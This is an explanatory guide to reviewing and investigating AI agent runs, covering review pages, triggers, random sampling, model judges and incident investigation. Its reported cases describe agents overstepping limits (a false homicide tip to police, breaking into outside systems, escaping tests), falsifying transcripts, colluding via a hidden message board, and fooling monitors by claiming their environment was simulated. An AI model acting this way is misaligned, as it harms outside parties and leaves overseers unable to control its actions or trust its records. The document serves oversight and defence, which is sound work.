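Telling people to check more carefully may not help much, because most reviewers who miss an error have checked something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions, but participants still submitted 43 of 71 such programs with the defect unresolved. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of those 43.

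In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant had done at least one check beyond the compulsory tests. The researchers traced how far these checks got:

- In 40 cases, the participant examined something that could plausibly go wrong in that task, rather than rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 35 of those, the check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised what the evidence meant.
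- In 26, the participant also fixed the defect. Two more defects were fixed by other routes.

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge didn't necessarily reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

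For order 4471, looking for the confirmation notice can't show whether the amount is right, because the notice appears whatever the amount. Comparing the payment provider's entry with the ticket would reveal a wrong amount. For each requirement, a reviewer should choose a check that would fail if the agent hadn't met it. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't do this when they treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

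Python beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results carry over to other work, the shop should have refunds reviewed by someone who knows its refund rules, even if that person has never used an agent.

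Alertness after a failure seems to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through the session, participants learned how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, but no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement. An operator could easily try this by showing reviewers the errors they missed.

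None of these experiments altered the record to hide an error, but the *Hearsay* study did, and a human panel missed most of the changes.

### Preventing an error or catching it in time

People can also oversee an agent before and during its run. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions than their ability to correct those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that remained.

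Planning and review therefore serve different purposes. A plan that fixes the refund at €48.00 might prevent the error, but a person who has approved a plan to "refund order 4471" is no better able to notice €480.00 in a box. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A dialog with the text "Refund €480.00? The ticket asks for €48.00" is much harder to overlook than a routine-looking "Issue refund?"

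Most people can't realistically watch the whole run. The developers in the interviews set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result, but rarely followed the agent as it worked. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, but a four-step refund that pays out the wrong amount shows no such signs.

### A review page for order 4471

These findings suggest a page that starts with the effect of the run and leaves the agent's description of it until last. The shop could build the following page from the records it already keeps, with some details invented here:

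| Part of the page | Entry | What the link opens |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | €480.00 paid to the customer | The payment provider's entry for refund R-20931 |
| Requirement: the order on the ticket | Met: both records give 4471 | Ticket T-8820 beside the refund entry |
| Requirement: the amount on the ticket | Contradicted: €48.00 requested, €480.00 refunded | The ticket beside the capture from just before Confirm, with the amount box outlined |
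| Requirement: only one refund | Met: the ledger lists one | The payment ledger for this order |
| Assumption | The customer wants the money on the original card | The capture of the form, with the payment method outlined |
| Not found | Any step in which the agent compared the amount with the ticket | The full list of actions |
| Not found | A grant that covers this amount | The receipt, with its empty grant field outlined |
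| Agent's message | "Refunded as asked": contradicted | The closing message in the transcript |

The payment comes first because the shop can't reverse it without asking the customer for the money. In a longer run, sent messages and permanent deletions would also go at the top, no matter how many harmless steps came before them.

The page should mark a requirement as "met" only when software has compared two records and at least one of them comes from outside the agent and its harness. If the only support is the agent's own statement, the page should show "not checked". This is the main change from the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, in which a false statement by the agent could get a green tick.

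"Not found" needs its own label because it is neither a pass nor a failure. One participant in the second study preferred the specification for this reason and felt that the other displays conveyed confidence in results that didn't deserve it. In the refund example, the agent may have compared the amounts without leaving a trace, so the "not found" entry means only that the reviewer can't count on the comparison having happened.

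The page should list an assumption when a different choice would have changed the result. Participants liked seeing assumptions, and two used them to find errors, but some became suspicious when the list was very short. Putting the most consequential assumption first, as one participant suggested, would probably help. Clicking a claim should open the one capture that best shows whether it is true, with the others one more click away, since people tend not to look through a whole set.

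Most of these features have had only a partial test, or none:

| Feature | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | Tested together | Errors possibly found faster, but no fewer missed, in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Separate mark for things not found | Tested only as part of that display | Participants' comments |
| Highlighted evidence for each claim | Tested in that display and, as live pages, in *HANSEL* | Faster review in *HANSEL*; no clear gain in accuracy in either |
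| Irreversible actions first | Proposed | The finding by Chen and colleagues that people must recognise risky moments |
| "Met" only after a comparison with an outside record | Proposed | The false ticks in the third study |
| A check for each requirement that would fail if it were unmet | Proposed | The failed checks that Dissanayake and colleagues traced |
| Planned steps beside the steps actually taken | Proposed by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Reports that resembled abandoned plans |
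| A question the reviewer must answer before seeing the result | Proposed for agent review | Earlier research on other AI-assisted decisions |

The last feature is a cognitive forcing function, a part of the interface that makes people think before they accept an answer. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest trying it. The refund page could have the support worker type the amount she expected before it displays the amount paid. This would be most useful when the instruction arrived by phone or in conversation, so the software has no ticket to compare with the payment.

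An operator can test the whole page without waiting for more research. It can take a set of finished runs, plant a wrong amount or recipient in some of them, and show staff half the set in the old display and the rest in the new one. The test should compare how many planted errors staff miss with each display, because speed and confidence improved in these experiments even when detection did not.

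### A checklist for the reviewer

The steps below are for reviewing a single run whose consequences matter, since nobody has time to review every run this way. The reviewer reads the agent's account near the end, so that a plausible story doesn't determine what they look for. No study has tested the sequence as a whole.

1. Read the original instruction and write down what must be true if the agent followed it, including amounts, recipients and how many times it should have acted.
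2. Look up each irreversible action in the system it affected, and compare the details with that list.
3. For every other requirement, choose a check that would fail if the agent hadn't met it. Don't count a success notice, or the agent's answer when asked to check its own work.
4. Open the capture behind each claim. Make sure that it comes from the right run and moment, and that it contains the fact claimed.
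5. Read the assumptions and ask which of them the person who gave the instruction would have wanted to decide.
6. Treat anything not found as an open question. If it could change the verdict, look for it in the full record.
7. Read the plan and the closing message, and look for promised steps that the agent never took.
8. Record the verdict as correct, wrong or undecided, with the evidence that settled it. For an undecided run, name the missing evidence.
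9. If the agent corrects something, start again from step 2, because the correction may have changed other things.

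## Choosing which runs to review

Few runs can get the careful review described in that checklist. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants using the ordinary trace took about four and a half minutes to catch an error. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 runs would take 750 hours. The shop's agent does 200 runs a day and reaches 10,000 in fifty days, so the shop has to choose which runs a person will read. The arithmetic below assumes that ten of the 10,000 runs did some harm, such as paying the wrong amount.

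### Rules that fire on risky actions

A trigger is a fixed rule that sends a run to a reviewer whenever the record contains a certain action or mismatch. Software can apply it to every run with very little computation, and the same record always produces the same result. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, uses a language model to judge 250 of its tasks, but doesn't need one for the 50 that involve a planted pop-up, because a program can check whether the agent's click landed inside the pop-up.

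A trigger on every refund would be useless to the shop, since nearly every run contains a refund. A trigger on refunds whose amount differs from the ticket would have caught order 4471 without flagging correct amounts. But it would miss the right amount refunded on the wrong order, unless somebody had written a rule for that too.

A case at Anthropic in July 2026 showed how a list of rules can miss a harmful action. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember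 someone near the scene.

Triggers copied from the list of forbidden actions could easily have missed this form submission. A trigger on any form sent to an outside website would have caught it, but would also have flagged many harmless forms. Limiting the trigger to police, government, medical and bank sites would have given reviewers a more manageable number of forms to check. It is safer to base triggers on who an action could affect than on what the agent's instructions prohibit.

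### What a random sample can show

Random sampling can turn up harms that nobody wrote a rule for, and it also gives an estimate of how common they are.

If a share *p* of all runs is harmful, the chance that 300 random runs include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994. A reviewer who finds no violation in 300 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs reviewed gives approximately the same upper limit. In 10,000 runs, a 1% rate would still mean 100 harmful runs, ten times as many as in the example.

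Finding rare cases takes much larger samples. If the shop reviews *n* of the 10,000 runs, the chance of missing all ten harmful ones is about (1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰. To reduce that to 5%, the shop has to review about 2,600 runs, which would take 195 hours. A sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of the ten.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. In the third study, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. If the shop's staff missed harmful runs at the same rate, a clean sample of 300 would be compatible with a harmful-run rate of about 1.8%. The shop would also need to review about 4,800 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

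The shop can use its reviewers' time better by sampling some runs more heavily. For example, it might review one in ten refunds above €200 and one in a hundred of the rest. Each error found among the large refunds then represents about ten errors, and each one found among the rest represents about a hundred. Without these weights, the shop would overestimate how often large refunds go wrong relative to small ones.

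### The arithmetic of false alarms

A language model can read every run and flag the suspicious ones for a person to review. Researchers usually call such a model a judge. It can detect problems that are hard to write a rule for, such as an agent promising a customer a discount the shop doesn't offer.

Suppose the model flags 90% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. It would flag nine of the ten harmful runs and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only one flag in 23 would be correct. But checking all 209 flagged runs would take about 16 hours, compared with 750 hours for reading all 10,000.

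The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harm is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the table below, the same detector's flags are almost always correct on a batch like that.

| Harmful runs | Caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
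|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 99% | 2% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 9 in 43 | 90% | 2% | 8 | 1 | 92% |

When harm is rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers far more than catching the last few harmful runs. One way to reduce them is to have a second model read the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, eight true flags and four false ones would remain. But models often make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

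Too many false alarms may also lead people to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem with the company's training environments. Monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

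### How accurately models judge agents' runs

Published results for model judges vary widely. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains web-agent runs that experts labelled for success, side effects and needless repetition. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) uses these runs to test current models as judges. The general-purpose models were right 77% to 89% of the time when they called a run successful, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. At those rates, if 9,000 of the shop's runs had succeeded and its staff read every run the judge didn't pass, they would read about 3,000 to 6,000 successful runs.

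Kev-4B, one of the quick "System-1" models that the paper tests as replacements, passed 88% of the successful runs, but about a third of the runs it passed had failed. Much of this difference comes from where the threshold for a pass is set. An operator should choose the threshold based on how many flagged runs its reviewers can check and how serious a missed failure would be.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) had much better results with a judge that scored computer-use agents in 16 applications. Three people re-scored a sample of runs without seeing the judge's scores. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of 480 it had rejected, 25 were full successes. The judges in the *AgentRewardBench* test received a shortened text version of the page and no screenshots, which may explain part of the gap. An operator can't assume that either result will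 apply to its own agent.

Models that judge safety also vary in how often they match people's verdicts, and people vary in how often they agree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people agreed on whether a run was safe in 128 of 160 cases, and GPT-5.4 matched their shared verdict in 109 of those 128. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave its annotators written safety criteria for each case. Two people agreed on 210 of 216 runs, and a model matched them on 202 of the 210. Specific criteria probably help both people and models. Even so, if a model got 8 in 210 of the shop's runs wrong, it would give about 380 wrong verdicts in 10,000 runs.

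Human labels are imperfect even when they record only success or failure. The annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs from *AgentRewardBench* that counted as high-quality successes and found that eight were failures. Some of the verdicts counted as judge errors in *AgentRewardBench* may therefore be correct.

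Long runs are harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that a computer-use run can last hundreds of steps, and that whether a step makes sense depends on the steps before it. In *The Art of Building Verifiers*, the automated checker agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. Narrower questions may be easier. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people agreed closely when labelling 2,264 single actions as on-task or as one of three kinds of deviation. Uninformative steps such as waiting had been removed first, and an operator could do the same before giving a run to a model.

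### What a judge can't know and what it too readily believes

A judge can catch an error only if the error changes something it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with 400 runs of a simulated support desk, adding a single fault to runs that had gone correctly. A small model judged the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model received the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but it was flagging the clean ones at the same rate.

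The model flagged 84% of all the planted faults that led to a wrong outcome, but it also flagged about 45% of the clean runs they were planted in. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates. A vendor that reports only the share of planted faults its judge caught leaves out how often the judge flags clean runs.

A model judge given only the request to refund order 4471 and the agent's closing message would be in the same position, so it also needs the payment entry.

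The agent's reasoning can also mislead the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took records of web agents and rewrote only the reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. The new reasoning described progress that hadn't happened, contradicted the screenshots or misdescribed the task. Judges then passed many runs that had failed.

### Anthropic's searches after an incident

Once reviewers know what a harmful run looks like, they can usefully search the stored records for others. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

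Within a day, the review found three incidents, the earliest from April. In six runs, Claude gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

A targeted search was the only practical way to find these six runs among 141,006, a rate of about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 would have had a 1.3% chance of including at least one of them, and reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

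But this search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic says it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material, because there was a lot to search and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained the incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The mistake was in deciding which runs to search. An operator can reduce this risk by taking its list of runs from the system that starts them and using network logs to check which ones went online.

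Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. People would have needed about 690,000 hours to read those at four and a half minutes each, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

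This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were no others. A search that caught only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first scan would also have excluded any harmful run without signs of internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

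The false homicide tip was one of these cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates that the police released. The tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

| What happened | When | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
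|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems | January | August | About seven months |
| The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

An operator can't rely on the people an agent affects to report the problem. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

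Until this summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample would nearly always miss events this rare. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has turned off internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

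Anthropic also tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The offline monitor is a language model that reads transcripts after the fact. Auto mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action and can block it.

| Incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | About 1% | 66% |
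| Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | About 50% | 55% |
| An internal research model broke into outside systems | Enough to flag the incident | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. The model kept writing that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. *Gaming the Judge* produced the same weakness artificially.

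Without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the internal research model's incident. It flagged the incident because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The actions alone didn't trigger a flag, perhaps because they didn't clearly show that anyone had been harmed. An operator should therefore have its automated reader review each run twice, once with the agent's own words and once without, and send the run to a person if either reading raises a flag. This will produce more false alarms.

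Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which block dangerous requests in its released products, flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident. They could have stopped these runs. But they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, so they wouldn't have helped anyone distinguish these runs from ordinary exercises. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in such tests because they flag so much.

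A newer monitor blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic built it after discovering them, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a new kind of failure.

### A review plan for the shop

The plan below covers 10,000 runs, or fifty days of the shop's work. The reading times are based on four and a half minutes per run. For the automated reader, they are also based on the error rates in the worked example.

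| Method | What the shop does | What it catches | What it is likely to miss | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Reviews every run in which the refund differs from the ticket, the agent's log differs from the payment ledger, part of the record is missing, or data goes to an unfamiliar site | Harms the shop foresaw, however rare | Harms nobody wrote a rule for | Depends on the number of mismatches |
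| Automated reader | Has a model read every run, with the payment entry, once with the agent's words and once without | Odd behaviour that is hard to put into a rule | Anything the record doesn't contain | About 16 hours, more with two readings |
| Random sample | Reviews 300 runs, whether or not anything flagged them | Any kind of problem that affects 1% of runs or more | Most problems as rare as one in a thousand | 22.5 hours |
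| Search | Searches all stored runs every three months, and at once after an incident at the shop or elsewhere | Earlier cases of a problem it now knows about | Runs it has deleted or left off the list | Depends on the results |

The automated reader and the random sample together require about 46 minutes of reading a day. If even that is too much, the shop should raise the reader's threshold before it cuts the sample, because without a sample it can't learn what the other methods miss.

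Reviewers of the random sample shouldn't know whether the model flagged a run. *ANCHOR* (2026) followed this practice when it checked an automated verifier on 100 random runs. People agreed with the verifier on 87 (95% interval: 79.0% to 92.2%). Such a sample measures overall agreement reasonably well, but it would probably contain no harmful runs, so it can't show what share of them the model catches.

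To measure how often the model catches errors, the shop has to plant errors in copies of finished runs and include the clean originals. If the model caught 27 of 30 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind could be from about 73% to 98%.

Using models from different companies could help reviewers decide which runs to check. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models classified 150 runs and disagreed on 74. People reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the runs on which the models agreed. If both models read every run at the shop, that rate of disagreement would leave reviewers with too many runs to check. The shop could instead have the second model read only the runs that the first one flagged. Reviewers would start with the runs that both flagged and still check some of the others, since models can agree and be wrong.

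When the random sample turns up a harmful run that nothing else caught, the organization should write a trigger to catch similar runs and search the older runs the same day. It should suspend any scheduled deletion until the search is finished.

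## Investigating an incident from its records

When a review finds a harmful run, someone has to work out what happened, how far it went and how to prevent a repeat. Security teams, air-accident investigators and software companies have long done this kind of work, and the order they follow also suits incidents involving agents. They first preserve the evidence, then define the scope, build a timeline, test whether the records are complete, separate facts from judgements and report the gaps.

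The most detailed public example involving agents is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and some of them falsified parts of their transcripts. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

### Preserving the evidence

RFC 3227, a 2002 guide to collecting evidence from computers, advises investigators to collect evidence before analysing it, and to start with the data that will disappear soonest. That usually means copying memory and the list of running programs before the disk. It also warns against shutting a machine down before the copying is finished. NIST's current guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), recommends that responders preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect,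 and record their own actions during the investigation.

If the agent is still doing harm, the operator has to stop it before anything else. Revoking its logins is better than switching off its machine, which would erase whatever was in memory. After that, a sensible order for a computer-use agent would be:

| Evidence | How it disappears | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open browser session, memory and files in the agent's container | The session ends or the container resets | Copy them before closing anything |
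| Recordings and model calls held by outside companies | Automatic deletion, often after about 30 days | Export them, and ask each company in writing to suspend deletion |
| The exact model, prompt and harness version | An update replaces them | Save the identifiers and files, and ask the provider to keep the model available |
| Transcript, receipts and screenshots | The retention schedule, or an edit | Copy them to storage that the agent and its team can't write to, and hash the copies |
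| Payment ledger and mail gateway log | Older details expire | Export the whole period, not only the disputed entry |

The operator should make these copies before asking the agent to explain itself. A question in the same session adds text to the transcript, and an agent with access to files may change them while looking for an answer. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 wording, has a related rule for serious incidents with high-risk systems. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

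OpenAI's agents had used the cache of Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR found agents that tried to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and it thinks the copy was probably intact. It couldn't rule out changes on 19 July, because it had no transcripts from the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure that day.

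An earlier copy would have removed the doubt, but nobody knew to make one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. An operator therefore can't rely on people to secure records after an alarm, and has to move them out of the agent's reach while it is still running.

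Aviation investigators have repeatedly lost recordings that were overwritten before anyone preserved them. In July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and the plane flew again before senior airline officials understood how serious the event was. The recording was overwritten, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to investigate without the pilots' conversation. In 2018, the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody disabled the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency.

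In both cases the aircraft survived, so its recorder kept running. Most agent incidents are similar, in that after a wrong refund the harness keeps running and records are still deleted on schedule. The comparison is weaker in other ways. A voice recorder is a sealed device that pilots don't write to, while an agent's record is spread over several companies and the agent may have access to some of it. Recorders also held only short recordings partly because of the hardware of their time, whereas an operator that deletes transcripts after 30 days has usually chosen to.

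### Fixing the scope

An investigation needs a list of questions, a time period and a list of systems, and someone has to be able to widen all three. OpenAI set the period for METR's work at 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had requested the last question.

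The starting date affects which causes an investigator can find. News reports dated the start of the incident to 9 July. METR dates the first message on the main board to the evening of 8 July, and found that agents had been using another board five hours earlier. OpenAI chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory. But OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May. An investigator who starts in July will notice that many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, but would have to start in May or earlier to learn why so many agents were ready to look for each other.

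For order 4471, the shop might ask why the agent refunded €480 instead of €48, whether it made the same mistake elsewhere, and why nothing stopped the payment. The refund happened on 12 June, but the shop should examine records starting from the last change before then to the model, the harness or the refund form, since any of them could have introduced the fault. The shop should also decide in advance what would extend the investigation. For example, a second refund that is wrong by a factor of ten would be a good reason to check every refund since that change.

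### Building a timeline from several clocks

Every system stamps its entries with its own clock, so an investigator has to measure the differences before putting events in order. RFC 3227 asks for a note of the gap between each system's clock and universal time (UTC). The shop's entries for the refund might look like this, with invented times:

| Source | Time as recorded | Corrected to UTC | Event |
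|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | 12:12:40, local time | 10:12:40 | The worker asks for a refund of €48.00 |
| Harness | 10:13:57 | 10:13:53 | The model asks to type 480.00 |
| Harness | 10:14:08 | 10:14:04 | The harness clicks Confirm |
| Payment provider | 10:14:05 | 10:14:05 | The provider issues a refund of €480.00 |

The network log shows that the harness's clock was about four seconds fast. The harness recorded the server's reply at 10:14:09, but the reply's header gives 10:14:05. This explains why the refund appears to have come three seconds before the click, which might otherwise make an investigator suspect a colleague of the agent's.

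METR had a harder version of the same problem because its transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by running the `date` command or receiving a dated reply from a website. They then assigned evenly spaced times to the actions between two such moments.

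To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so it is a poor measure of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates that fell between known times were within a few minutes.

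A timestamp error of a few minutes can obscure who did something first, though it doesn't matter for a chart of activity by the hour. At least three agents seem to have falsified the output of a tool call shortly before the agent whose method spread to the others. METR doesn't know why the earlier methods didn't spread, and lists inaccurate timestamps among the possible explanations.

### Testing whether the records are complete

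A timeline can look convincing even if most of the activity is missing. On its first visit, METR received about 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much of the attack these transcripts covered, the investigators needed a second record that didn't depend on that search, and the message board provided one.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the writers of three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts apparently held only around 30% of the relevant activity.

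OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. These were chosen by a simpler rule that included any run in which an agent had accessed the board. METR drew another 100 messages and located the exact action behind 93 of them. It matched six more to an agent in the collection but not to a specific action, and couldn't trace the last one. Some of the actions it couldn't locate were in parts of the record lost when a container reset, or came after a transcript had been cut short.

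If 99 of 100 sampled messages trace to a known agent, the 95% interval for the true share is about 94.6% to almost 100%, so METR's "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. For exact actions, 93 out of 100 gives an interval of 86% to 97%, which is consistent with METR's estimate of a bit over 90%.

The test has limits that a larger sample wouldn't fix. AI analysts did the matching and could have made false matches. Agents that wrote many messages were more likely to be sampled, and agents that only read the board couldn't be sampled. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the board doesn't include those exchanges.

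Still, the check changed the investigation's outcome. METR did not learn that some tool calls in the transcripts were false until its third visit, when it had the larger collection. If it had stopped after the two days first planned, its report would have missed this, and readers would have trusted the transcripts more than they should have.

The shop runs the same kind of test when it compares its log with the payment ledger. Software can check all 200 refunds each day. Sampling makes sense when matching takes judgement, as it did for METR.

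### Why AI analysts read most of it, and what they got wrong

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only one million, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read them all, or some 36 working years. The board also held more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had three people and six days, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free.

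The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. Some of their errors were ordinary but hard to spot. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls, and a later search aimed at them missed the one made by the agent that had founded the message board. A search for agents that thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real.

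A subtler problem was that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In the clearest case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless title, and the analyst that wrote it up didn't make plain that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

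GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not see any analyst lie, but says it might have missed it if one had. It believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

An operator who needs AI to read its records can reduce these risks with the precautions used in routine review, such as using a model from a second company and planting test cases. The operator should also require the AI analyst to cite where in the record each passage it relies on appears. People should read the passages behind any finding that would lead to an accusation or a large payment. These steps do not fully replace reading the record, and investigators who depend on AI analysts should state which findings a person has checked.

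### Keeping facts apart from judgements

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international rules for investigating air accidents, prescribes a report in four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. A reader who disagrees with the analysis can then go back to the facts. The shop's report on its June refunds could make the distinction line by line:

| Statement | Status | Basis |
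|---|---|---|
| The ticket for order 4471 asked for €48.00, and the customer received €480.00 | Fact | The ticket and the payment ledger |
| The model asked the harness to type 480.00 | Fact | The transcript, and the provider's copy of the call if it still exists |
| The model made a mistake and wasn't hiding anything | Judgement | It typed the amount openly, and nothing shows that it had noticed the error |
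| A check on the amount would have prevented the payment | Judgement | The form accepted any amount up to the order's total |
| Who or what made the €35 refund on order 4480 | Unknown | The agent and staff share the account, and no run contains the refund |

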